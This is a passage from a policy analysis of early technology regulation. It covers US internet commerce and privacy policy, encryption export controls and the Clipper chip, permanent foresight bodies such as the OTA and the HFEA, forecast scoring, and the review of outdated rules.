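Five days after the Supreme Court's decision, the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which eighteen agencies had produced under Ira Magaziner, a presidential adviser. Magaziner called it a commitment by government not to act, according to *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a law firm's newsletter. President Clinton ordered agency heads to follow its principles in anything they did about electronic commerce (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). The private sector was to lead, and agencies were to encourage self-regulation wherever appropriate.

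The White House based the policy on three expectations. It expected online commerce to reach "tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century", provided that governments held back. It thought that rules for the internet would probably be "outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially if they named particular technologies. And it expected technology to solve many privacy problems. The harm that most concerned the officials was regulation itself. They saw signs of new taxes, licences and content controls abroad and applied the reasoning of the precautionary principle to governments, wanting to pre-empt these measures "before they take root".

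The growth forecast was accurate. Estimates of American online retail sales in 1999 ranged from $20 billion to $33 billion. The Framework was less hands-off than its reputation suggests. Officials wanted stronger copyright, uniform contract law and prosecution of online fraud. They preferred to monitor electronic payment systems case by case, but accepted that government might eventually have to ensure their safety. On privacy, they promised to reconsider if self-regulation failed, but they set no deadline for judging it and did not define failure. People who want a light touch for AI still cite the Framework, though *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that the internet's model may suit AI that poses minimal risks.

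### What the Federal Trade Commission measured

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, supplied the measure that the Framework lacked. It had studied online privacy since 1995 and judged websites by four principles. A site should tell people what it collects, give them a choice about how it uses the information, let them see and correct their records, and keep the data secure.

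The FTC surveyed commercial websites in 1998 and again in early 2000. Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, ran the survey in between.

| Share of websites that | 1998 | 1999 | 2000, random sample | 2000, busiest sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected personal information | 92% | | 97% | 99% |
| Disclosed anything about their practices | 14% | 66% | 88% | 100% |
| Addressed all four principles, at least in part | | 10% | 20% | 42% |
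| Met the standards for notice and choice | | | 41% | 60% |
| Displayed the seal of a self-regulation scheme | | | 8% | 45% |

The jump from 14 to 66 per cent exaggerates the improvement, because the later surveys sampled only heavily visited sites. The FTC itself warned against comparing the two figures directly. A site could also get credit for a principle by posting a vague sentence about it, so the figures for 2000 measure what companies wrote more than how they behaved.

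The worst results in the 1998 survey were for sites aimed at children. According to the FTC, fewer than 10 per cent of these sites gave parents any control over the information they collected. Within months, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which requires sites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Act also gave the FTC the power to write and enforce the rules.

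For everyone else, the FTC could only punish unfair or deceptive practices. Breaking a published privacy policy counted as deception, but if a company had no policy, there was usually nothing to enforce, so companies took on more legal risk by making privacy promises than by making none. In *Privacy Online* (2000), the FTC therefore asked Congress for a general law based on the four principles, written in broad, technology-neutral terms, with an agency to fill in the details.

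The vote was three to two, and the FTC published statements from both dissenters. Orson Swindle objected that no figures could ever be high enough to satisfy the majority, and cited reports that companies were abandoning children's services to escape the new law. Thomas Leary, who dissented in part, worried that more privacy notices would not leave consumers better informed, since the notices varied so widely. He favoured a law on clearer disclosure.

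To persuade Congress, the majority cited forecasts of lost trade. One study estimated that privacy fears had reduced online sales by up to $2.8 billion in 1999. Another suggested that the losses could reach $18 billion by 2002, against projected sales of $40 billion, if nobody eased those fears. Congress passed no law, and online retail sales in 2002 came to about $45 billion. People kept buying from websites even though they told pollsters they distrusted them. The agency was right that companies were collecting data with few limits, but this did not hurt the market as the agency had expected.

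In October 2001 Timothy Muris, the new chairman appointed by President Bush, withdrew the request. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) said that a 1999 law on financial privacy had just produced "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". He argued that a law for the internet alone made little sense because companies collected more information offline. He also said that growth had slowed and that nobody had good figures on costs and benefits. He promised instead to spend 50 per cent more on privacy, enforce existing laws more strictly and create a national do-not-call list for telemarketers.

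Muris's plan produced the do-not-call list, which opened in 2003 and became one of the agency's most popular measures. But telephone sales were a different problem from websites' use of data. Anthony (2001), in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda*, supported the enforcement plan but saw no case for dropping the request, because industry as a whole was still failing to regulate itself. A Senate committee took up a privacy bill the next spring and asked every commissioner for comments (Thompson, 2002), but the full Senate never voted on the bill.

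### Encryption, the exception

While the White House was urging other governments to leave the internet alone, it was trying to influence how people encrypted their messages. The FBI had worried since the mid-1980s that new technology was outpacing its ability to wiretap, according to the GAO's *Advanced Communications Technologies Pose Wiretapping Challenges* (1992). Cheap encryption looked worse than mobile phones or satellites, because police with a court order could still intercept a call but would hear only noise.

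The officials were acting on a forecast about encryption, because there was little sign of it at the time. The director of the National Security Agency told a Senate subcommittee in April 1994 that its monitoring showed little encrypted traffic, according to an Australian government review published by Electronic Frontiers Australia. Harvard's *Privacy in Cyberspace* reports that the share of the FBI's computer-related cases involving encryption or passwords rose from 2 per cent in 1994 to 7 per cent in 1997.

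The government's first remedy was the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993 for use in telephones. Each chip had its own secret key, which the government split into two halves held by different agencies. With each encrypted call, the phone also sent a block of data containing that call's key, locked with the chip's own key. Police with a court order could collect both halves, unlock the block and listen. Private buyers were free to choose other products, and most did. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that the checksum used to validate the block was only 16 bits long. A user could therefore try about 65,000 fake blocks and expect to find one that the receiving chip would accept, which gave the caller strong encryption that the police could not open. The government eventually dropped the scheme.

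Export controls had more effect. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could freely sell abroad only software with keys of about 40 bits. By 1997, a roomful of ordinary computers could try all of the roughly one trillion possible 40-bit keys within hours. Companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product, so the limit also weakened what they sold at home.

Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the policy. Thirteen of the sixteen members of its committee had security clearances, and all thirteen agreed that the public could debate the matter properly without seeing the secret evidence. The committee concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that widespread private use of encryption was "inevitable in the long run", and that export controls could slow the spread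 of products but not contain knowledge. It judged that the benefits of encryption outweighed the harms, since the same technology that hid criminals' conversations also protected banks, power grids and ordinary people from criminals. It wanted no limits on encryption within the United States and a gradual loosening of export controls. Tech Monitor reported that the committee also opposed any immediate push for escrowed keys, though it accepted pilot projects.

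The administration was slow to relax its export controls on encryption. In 1997 it was still promoting systems that kept a spare key for the police, and the Framework endorsed them. But foreign firms were selling strong encryption, and American software companies were lobbying hard. In 1998 campaigners built a machine for under $250,000 that cracked the government's own 56-bit standard in less than three days. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption of any strength after a single technical review.

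Court statistics show how the forecast fared.

| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps authorised | 4,148 | 1,735 |
| Wiretaps that met encryption | 13 (0.3%) | 525 (30%) |
| Wiretaps that officials could not decipher | At least 4 | 486 (28%) |

The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) treated the 2015 figures as proof of a false alarm, a fair reading at the time. Encryption then became automatic in the most popular messaging apps. The 2025 figures, from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, show that the FBI's prediction came true, about two decades late. They may understate the problem, because police have little reason to seek an order for an app they know they cannot read. But arrests from wiretaps rose by 3 per cent in 2025 although the number of wiretaps fell by 24 per cent, so encryption has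 not made wiretapping useless.

Escrowed keys would have created security risks of their own. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) argued in *Keys under doormats* that giving governments access to all communications would make everyone less secure. A 1994 law required American telephone companies to make their networks easy to tap. In 2024 American officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into several of these companies and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. Officials then advised worried Americans to use encrypted messaging apps.

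### What restraint gained and what it cost

Americans spent about $1.2 trillion in online shops in 2024, and many of the world's largest internet companies are American. It is hard to say how much of this is due to government restraint. China also built giant internet companies, despite heavy censorship, though it kept foreign rivals out. The best evidence that privacy rules do harm comes from Europe's general privacy law of 2018. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps had little value, but a similar law in 2000 would presumably have stopped some good websites as well as some bad ones.

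The internet also caused harms. Officials could not have known about some of them at the time, but they did know about privacy. The FTC had measured the problem twice by 2000, yet by 2025 Congress had still passed no general privacy law, although about twenty states had. Even the agency's biggest privacy penalty, $5 billion from Facebook in 2019, depended on the company having broken its promises. This looks like a regulatory false negative, but the proposed law might not have prevented much. It relied heavily on notices, and Leary and Muris were right to doubt that people would read them.

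Experts also foresaw the security problem. In 1996 the National Research Council described criminals running up credit card bills in other people's names. It blamed weak security mostly on careless users and badly built products, which better technology alone would not fix. Muris counted about 100,000 complaints and inquiries about identity theft in the FTC's records by late 2001. In 2024 the agency received 1.1 million reports of it. Frank points out that the law still hardly defines who is liable for insecure software, and quotes legal scholars who knew of no court that had found a software engineer negligent for writing it. The decision to hold back did not create this gap in the law, but no one closed it in the years that followed.

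The warnings about children covered pornography and data collection. Nobody in 1997 could have forecast social media feeds that adjust themselves to keep a twelve-year-old watching. The 1998 law is poorly suited to these feeds, because a general-audience service can avoid most of its duties by banning users under 13 and not looking closely for them. The Surgeon General reported in 2023 that nearly 40 per cent of American children aged 8 to 12 used social media. How much it harms them is still disputed. Later that year, a National Academies committee concluded that research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population, though it accepted that some adolescents are harmed.

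Officials in 1997 also expected competition and consumer choice to define the online market, but in 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The officials' mistake also undermined the case for self-regulation on privacy, because a company has less reason to regulate itself well if customers cannot easily leave.

### Verdict on the four tests

The FCC foresaw unusually early that computers and telephones would merge, and the White House was right about growth. Both the White House and Congress expected too much of filters and self-regulation. The FTC identified a real privacy problem but predicted the wrong consequence. The FBI was right about encryption but far too early, and the controls that followed helped foreign software firms more than the police.

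The FCC had the staff and legal authority to act, and had used both before the internet existed. The FTC had the evidence by 1998 but gained authority only over children's data. The outcome might have been different if the Framework had linked its promise to reconsider with a specific figure in the FTC's surveys.

The FCC's distinction worked well for dial-up but badly for broadband. Section 230 has lasted almost unchanged, but it now protects companies whose software, unlike Prodigy's, chooses what each user sees. The export limits on encryption were out of date within a few years, but they were still doing damage in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys of the 1990s.

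Government restraint benefited internet companies most, and consumers gained cheap access and many free services. It hurt people whose data was sold or lost by companies, and victims of harmful posts who could not sue the sites that carried them. The FCC's rules are the clearest case of early action that served the public, because they targeted the firms with the power to shut others out.

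## Permanent foresight offices and probability forecasts in government

Most of the agencies in the earlier cases looked ahead only when they had to deal with a particular technology. The NIH formed its committee after biologists warned about gene splicing, and the FAA forecast drone numbers while drafting rules for drones. Some governments have instead made looking ahead a permanent job. The four designs below differ most in who has to respond to the results, and that difference mattered at least as much as the quality of the forecasts.

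| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, US, 1972 to 1995 | Requests from congressional committees | Reports that set out options but recommend none | Nobody |
| Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, UK, since 1990 | Journals, conferences, expert advice and clinics' licence applications | A yearly list of priorities, scientific reviews and licences | The Authority itself, or Parliament if the law must change |
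| Regulatory Horizons Council, UK, since 2019 | A yearly work programme that the government sets | Reports that recommend changes to rules | Ministers, within three months under a 2026 charter |
| Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, US, 2008 to 2009 | Data that firms volunteer | Reports on what the firms sent | Nobody |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. According to Kunkle's *New Challenge or the Past Revisited* (1995), the idea grew out of a wish to control technology's damage to the environment, but Congress mainly wanted technical advice from outside the executive branch.

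The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* reports that committee chairs requested the office's studies and a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw them. The office could have no more than 143 staff for most of its last decade, so it relied heavily on contractors. By 1995 it had produced about 750 reports and papers, and its budget had reached $21.3 million a year.

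No committee or agency had to reply to a report from the Office of Technology Assessment. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* noted that the reports only occasionally had a clear, identifiable impact. One probable example is a 1983 report that found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them this way.

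The office's best-known forecast was right, but it made the office enemies. In 1984 it published a study by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defence, who doubted that President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles could work. The United States never built the shield. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office of political bias, and government weapons scientists disputed the study's technical details. Three reviewers chosen by the office's director advised against withdrawing it.

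Both supporters and critics complained most often that the office was slow. A study could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports often appeared well after Congress had made its decisions. The office's design was partly at fault. Committees tended to ask about matters already before them, so a permanent office with the staff to look far ahead spent much of its time trying to keep up with the legislative calendar.

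The new Republican majority in Congress defunded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, arguing that other bodies did the same work. The office closed that September, less than five months before Congress passed the ban on online indecency and Section 230. Nobody can show that a report from the office would have improved either provision. The Government Accountability Office later took up the work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. It did not set up a dedicated office until 2019, with 49 analysts and plans for 140.

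### The fertility regulator

The birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in 1978, led the British government to appoint a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended legislation and a licensing body with both "executive and advisory powers" (Cave, 2023, *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*). Parliament followed the advice in 1990 and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses and inspects clinics and embryo research. The Authority gets most of its money from fees, which probably helped it survive several proposals to abolish or merge it.

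In 2004 the HFEA added horizon scanning, a regular search for coming technologies that may need a policy response. Quinn (2017), in *Prioritisation of horizon scanning issues*, explains the yearly cycle. Staff collect new techniques from journals, conferences and an international panel of experts, then check each one against five criteria:

- it falls within the HFEA's remit
- clinics are likely to introduce it within two to three years
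- many patients would want it
- it is technically feasible
- it raises ethical issues or public interest.

A technique that meets three criteria is a high priority, and one that meets two is a medium priority. A scientific committee reviews the list and uses it to plan its work for the year. The criteria do not cover how much harm a technique might do, which the HFEA considers later.

Mitochondrial donation shows the whole process. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in that DNA can cause severe, often fatal disease. To avoid passing them on, an embryologist moves the main DNA from the mother's egg into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria and has had its own main DNA removed. The transfer can happen before fertilisation (spindle transfer) or just after it (pronuclear transfer).

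The table draws on Craven, Herbert and colleagues (2015), in *Research into Policy*, and on the timeline in the HFEA's *Scientific review* (2016). Craven and colleagues belonged to the Newcastle University team that developed the treatment, and they were rebutting critics who said Parliament had rushed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1998 | HFEA and a genetics advisory body recommend allowing embryo research on mitochondrial disease |
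| May 2004 | Newcastle team applies for a research licence, which it receives in September 2005 |
| 2008 | Parliament adds a clause under which later regulations could permit treatment |
| May 2010 | HFEA's scientific committee considers the research |
| 2011 to 2014 | Three reviews by an expert panel, and two public consultations |
| February 2015 | Regulations pass by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons and 280 to 48 in the Lords |
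| December 2016 | After a fourth review, HFEA allows clinics to apply |

Officials had discussed mitochondrial donation six years before the horizon scan began, and the researchers brought it to the regulator when they needed a licence, so the scan did not discover it. Regulators with licensing powers get this kind of early warning automatically, because firms and scientists have to describe their plans. The FAA, by contrast, had to guess how many people would buy drones.

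The 2008 clause was the cleverest step. Parliament did not yet know whether the treatment would work, so it created a way to permit it later without reopening the whole act. MPs had reason to want this, because one of their committees had found that the act and the HFEA "had not kept pace" with medicine and social attitudes, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Science and technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws*.

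The expert panel then listed the experiments it wanted done before anyone treated a patient. In 2011 it asked for tests of pronuclear transfer in monkeys, but by 2013 it considered them difficult and unnecessary. The 2016 call for evidence was open for only eight days, although the panel also interviewed researchers and read unpublished results.

The panel's main worry in 2016 was that a few of the mother's mitochondria travel with her nuclear DNA. In three studies of stem cells grown from treated embryos, the mother's mitochondrial DNA stayed scarce in most cell lines but increased in 5 of 31, sometimes nearly replacing the donor's. Nobody knew whether this would happen in a baby. The panel therefore recommended treatment only for women whose embryos were unlikely to pass ordinary genetic screening, with prenatal tests and long-term monitoring of the children.

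Newcastle got its treatment licence in March 2017, but the HFEA took nearly another year to approve the first two patients (Progress Educational Trust, *Women selected for mitochondrial donation in UK*). By May 2023 there had been fewer than five births, a figure relayed by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Media coverage of mitochondrial DNA transfer techniques in the UK* (2023). By July 2025 the HFEA had approved 35 patients, and eight babies had been born (HFEA, 2025). That is about four approvals a year, whereas Newcastle University (2016) had hoped to treat up to 25 patients a year.

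The fear about leftover mitochondria was reasonable. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* reports that the share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood ranged from undetectable to 16 per cent. The early embryos in the Newcastle laboratory carried over less than 2 per cent, so the share probably grew in at least one child, though it remained well below the level that usually causes illness. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* reports that all eight babies were healthy at birth and have developed normally. One later had an irregular heartbeat and high blood fats, which responded to treatment, and another had epilepsy that went away. The oldest was five, and eight children are too few to reveal a rare side effect.

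Clinics elsewhere went ahead without such checks. A New York team travelled to Mexico to carry out the first treatment that led to a birth, in 2016, and a Ukrainian clinic was soon using the technique for infertility. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on an investigation by the journal *Nature*, describes clinics on three continents that offer it to older women with no mitochondrial disease, including one in Kyiv that charges from $7,400. In one of the few human studies, which had no control group, 3 of 6 women under 36 gave birth, compared with 3 of 19 aged 36 to 39. British law permits mitochondrial donation only to avoid serious mitochondrial disease, so clinics there cannot sell it as an infertility treatment.

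This caution made families wait longer. Some women must have become too old for IVF in the fourteen years between the first research application and the first approved patients. It is hard to say how much of the delay the regulator caused, because the techniques were not ready for most of that time.

### The Regulatory Horizons Council

The British government set up the Regulatory Horizons Council in 2019 to advise on rules for new technology across all sectors. In October 2024, ministers launched a Regulatory Innovation Office. Global Entrepreneurship Network's *Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO)* describes it as a merger of the Council and another existing body. The Council formally became part of the office a year after the launch.

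In February, the Regulatory Horizons Council (2026) published a charter with rules for how ministers respond to its advice, which the OTA lacked. Ministers must publish a formal response within three months, saying whether they accept or reject each recommendation and giving reasons when they disagree. For recommendations they accept, they must provide a timetable, and the Regulatory Innovation Office is then accountable for carrying them out.

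The Council gives up some independence for this influence. The government sets its work programme each year, although members may suggest other topics, and its staff come from the Regulatory Innovation Office. Its purpose is the "rapid and safe introduction" of innovations, and the office's first priorities were space, engineering biology, drones and other autonomous technology, and AI in healthcare. The Regulatory Innovation Office's *One Year On* (2025) highlights £8.9 million in grants for "pro-innovation regulation". A body with this brief will tend to look for rules that are too strict, and is less likely to warn of a harm that no firm wants to discuss.

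The Council's influence is clearest in nuclear fusion. In 2021 it recommended leaving future fusion plants to the ordinary environmental and workplace safety regulators, because the plants cannot melt down as fission reactors can and would hold far less dangerous material. Ministers agreed in 2022, and a 2023 act exempted fusion plants from nuclear site licences. Developers now know which rules they face years before anyone builds a commercial plant. No one will know whether the forecast of low risk is right until such plants are running. The charter's deadlines are also too new to judge.

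### Asking firms for data on nanomaterials

Nanomaterials are made of particles or fibres so small that their size changes how they behave. A familiar substance can become stronger or more reactive, and officials feared that it might also become more toxic. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a legal problem similar to the Agriculture Department's with engineered crops. Firms must notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but it treated a nanoscale form of an existing chemical as the same chemical, so a firm could make nanoscale silver without notice. Carbon nanotubes did require notice because their molecular structure differs from graphite's.

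In January 2008 the EPA invited firms to submit data on nanoscale materials voluntarily, according to its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008). Firms could send data they already had under the basic programme or run new tests under an "in-depth" programme. Officials contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. By December, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to take part in testing, according to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009).

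The EPA estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale had gone unreported. That figure is rough, because the agency compiled its list of products from two databases that did not verify their entries. The agency also made a narrower comparison, of 91 existing chemicals that firms probably sold in nanoscale form, and found that the submissions covered only 15 of them as commercial products. Few submissions included studies of toxicity, the main thing the agency needed to know about.

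The EPA nevertheless judged that the programme "can be considered successful", because it had learned a good deal about uses and workplace precautions. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) took the opposite view, and the numbers support it. A similar British scheme had attracted only 11 submissions in about two years. The poor response is hardly surprising, since volunteering worrying data invited regulation and firms lost nothing by keeping quiet.

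Mandatory measures worked better than voluntary ones. Firms had sent the EPA more than 50 notices for new nanoscale chemicals since 2005, and the agency had responded by limiting uses, requiring gloves and respirators, and in some cases demanding tests. It did not require one-time reports on existing nanomaterials until 2017, eight years after concluding that most companies would not test theirs voluntarily.

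The harms forecast for nanomaterials have mostly not appeared, but the evidence is thin. In 2008 researchers found that long, stiff carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in mice, and in 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed one type as possibly carcinogenic to humans. In 2009 Chinese doctors blamed nanoparticles in paint for the illness of seven factory workers, two of whom died, but the workshop had almost no ventilation and other scientists disputed the diagnosis. Nobody has documented an epidemic, but asbestos took decades to cause cancer, so it is too early to call the alarm false.

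### Scoring probability forecasts

None of these offices regularly attached numbers to its warnings, so nobody could score them. A probability forecast can be scored if the question has a definite answer by a fixed date. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose that in 2024, when Congress gave the FAA four months to propose its rule on long-distance drone flights, a forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that the agency would meet the deadline. The FAA was nearly 11 months late, so the forecaster would score (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A colleague who said 20 per cent would score 0.04. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.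 A score on one question is little evidence of skill, so organisers average scores over many questions.

IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence services, ran the largest test. From 2011 to 2015 it had university teams forecast about 500 questions on world affairs, most of which it could settle within a year. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. IARPA compared each team's forecasts with the average forecast of a control group. The project beat the control group by about 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

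An hour of training in probability improved the volunteers' accuracy by roughly 10 per cent. The top 2 per cent, whom the organisers called superforecasters, averaged 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for everyone else, on a version of the scale that runs to 2. Their lead persisted when they worked in teams the following year, which suggests it was not just luck. On 139 shared questions, the project's best method scored about a third better than a prediction market that intelligence officers ran on a classified network. Much of that advantage seems to have come from how the project combined its forecasts, so it does not show that amateurs knew more than analysts with secret information.

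The intelligence agencies that paid for the research made limited use of it. Their internal prediction market closed around 2020, and officials involved blamed weak support from managers and questions that policymakers did not need answered. Britain started an internal forecasting site, Cosmic Bazaar, the same year, and about 1,300 officials and allies used it in the first twelve months. Virginia's health department sponsored public forecasting tournaments on covid from 2021 to help with planning. Of these cases, Virginia's is the closest to regulation.

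There is very little evidence that probability forecasts have changed a regulator's decision. No published case from 2025 or 2026 appears to show an agency tightening, loosening or delaying a technology rule because of scored probabilities. This may be partly because American courts expect an agency to explain its reasoning, a requirement over which the Agriculture Department lost its rule on engineered crops. A 30 per cent forecast does not explain how the harm would occur.

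Regulators' questions are also harder to score. An official deciding on a rule wants to know how much harm would occur with and without it, but only one of those outcomes can be observed. Many harms take longer to appear than the year or so that a typical tournament question covers, and experts have a patchy record on long-range forecasts.

Scoring forecasts works worst for rare disasters. If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 1 per cent will on average score only 0.0016 better than one who says 5 per cent. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about 100 such questions. An agency could still score forecasts of more ordinary matters, such as how many firms will report data or whether a rule will be issued on time. In 2008, the EPA might have found it useful to ask how many of the 150 companies would reply.

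### Verdict on the four tests

The OTA was right about missile defence, and the HFEA's panel was right to worry about leftover mitochondria. It is not yet known whether the forecast behind the nanomaterials programme or the Council's forecast on fusion was right.

The HFEA was the best prepared because it had experts and licensing power long before mitochondrial donation was ready. The OTA had expertise but no power to act, and the EPA had legal powers that it was slow to use. The Council has neither a regulator's powers nor a large staff, so it depends on ministers keeping their promises.

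Britain's rules on mitochondrial donation still suit the treatment that clinics use, but they allow only two techniques and exclude polar body transfer, which an expert panel thought in 2016 showed great promise. The EPA's practice of treating nanoscale and ordinary forms of a substance as one chemical never suited nanomaterials.

The HFEA served the children of treated families well and protected other patients from an expensive, unproven treatment, though some families waited too long. Firms benefited most from the EPA's voluntary approach, which let them stay silent for nine years. Permanent staff helped only where an application or a deadline forced a decision.

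## Why early rules go out of date and how some are kept current

A deadline can also make an agency review an existing rule, but few rules have one. The FAA's 250-gram limit for drones and the Agriculture Department's 1987 test for engineered crops are both still in force.

### Three causes of obsolescence

Some rules fail because the criterion that triggers them no longer identifies the risk. This happened to the American and European rules on engineered crops when developers adopted newer methods. Both rules needed a workable way to redefine that criterion, and a better forecast of harm would not have prevented either failure.

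Other rules are written for a use that never arrives. EU legislators, for example, limited daily stablecoin payments with Libra in mind. Price forecasts can fail in the same way. In 2012 American regulators set fuel-economy targets for cars up to 2025, partly to shield drivers from rising fuel prices. By 2016 oil was cheap, and John Graham, a former White House regulatory official, warned in a talk that the original case for the targets was at risk. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the report of a conference held by a Swiss risk-research centre, summarises his talk.

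Finally, rules go out of date because nobody has the duty or the money to review them. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an example at the same conference. Regulators once required manufacturers to add extra metal to cast parts because casting was unpredictable. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains.

Neglect can also leave a rule too lax. In 1976 the FDA accepted trans fats, which food companies make by hardening vegetable oil, as safe. In 1993 researchers studying a large group of American nurses linked trans fats to heart disease. The agency did not require labels until 2003 and did not move towards a ban until 2013. Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that the delay caused 7,000 to 30,000 extra deaths a year (Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*).

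### The survey of 32 initiatives

Planned adaptation is the remedy for neglecting to update rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, set two conditions for it. An agency or legislature must commit in advance to reassessing the policy, and someone must systematically gather new facts for the reassessment.

Presidents Carter in 1978, Reagan in 1981, George H. W. Bush in 1992 and Clinton in 1993 all ordered agencies to review old rules. McCray and colleagues collected 32 initiatives to find out what had come of such orders. They drew eleven from a 1996 summary of the reports that nearly 40 agencies filed after Bush gave them 90 days to review their rules. They found twelve more by asking administrative lawyers, agency staff and others, and added nine government-wide measures.

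The researchers first checked whether each initiative had happened and had dealt with the substance of rules rather than paperwork, which ruled out over half. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept one. They also found no sign that the FAA had gone ahead with a plan to ask the public for its "worst three" rules. In 2002 the White House budget office reported that the public had nominated 71 rules for reconsideration. It picked 23 for the agencies to defend in writing, but had apparently abandoned the exercise by 2004.

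A few of the remaining cases showed "changing without learning". The Transportation Department, for instance, dropped about 70 rules with no sign that it had studied their effects. Several more showed "learning without changing". The federal highway safety agency published a series of reports on how well its old rules worked, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used one to adjust a rule.

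Five programmes met both conditions.

| Programme | Who gathers the evidence | Who acts on it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality standards | EPA research staff, checked by outside scientists | EPA administrator | Reviews run late |
| Aircraft safety | National Transportation Safety Board | Mainly the FAA | Much of the learning follows accidents |
| Drug safety after approval | FDA, largely from doctors' reports | FDA | Doctors have little reason to report |
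| Human nutrition standards | National Academies panels | Agencies that write food labels and advice | Core funding ended in 1995 |
| Animal nutrition standards | National Academies panels | State governments, for animal feed | Reviews wait for a group of sponsors |

The share of American rules that agencies keep current is probably much lower than five in 32, because the sample included only rules that someone had promised to review. The count of five is also uncertain. In his 2016 slides, Oye counted four cases from the same survey, leaving out aircraft and drugs and adding a review of radiation standards. He noted that all four concerned standards, such as a safe level of exposure, rather than the rules that tell firms how to meet them. Four of the original five cases involve the National Academies, and McCray may have found those more easily because he once ran the policy division there.

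No agency in the survey was keen to set up such a system. Congress imposed the reviews of air quality and also reformed accident investigation. In 1974 a cargo door came off a DC-10 near Paris, and the crash killed 346 people. Critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the safety board's earlier advice about the doors. A 1975 law made the board independent of the department it had shared with the FAA. The board has since issued well over 10,000 recommendations, and the authorities have carried out more than 80 per cent of them. Because the board cannot change rules, it has no past decision to defend when it investigates a crash.

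### The standard for fine particles

McCray and colleagues consider particulate matter, the dust, soot and droplets in the air, the most important subject of American regulation. The White House budget office had attributed about three-quarters of the measured benefits of federal rules to clean-air regulation, and one estimate attributed 90 per cent of those clean-air benefits to controlling particles. Together, the figures suggest that controlling particles accounts for about two-thirds of all the measured benefits, though with wide uncertainty.

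In 1977 Congress ordered the EPA to review its standards for the main air pollutants by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. A review has four steps.

1. EPA research staff summarise what scientists know about the pollutant's effects on health.
2. An independent committee of outside scientists checks the summary and recommends any change in the standard.
3. EPA policy staff assess whether the evidence calls for a different limit.
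4. The administrator proposes a decision, takes public comment and makes it final, explaining any important departure from the committee's advice.

The administrator must choose a level that protects public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the courts do not let the administrator consider cost.

Scheduling reviews met only the first condition for planned adaptation. Congress met the second by giving the EPA much more money for particle research than the agency had requested. The National Academies advised on how to divide the money, and a ten-year programme focused on the questions that the next reviews would have to settle. Scheduled reviews also give scientists and funders a reason to pursue this research, since few people will fund work on a decision that everybody regards as closed.

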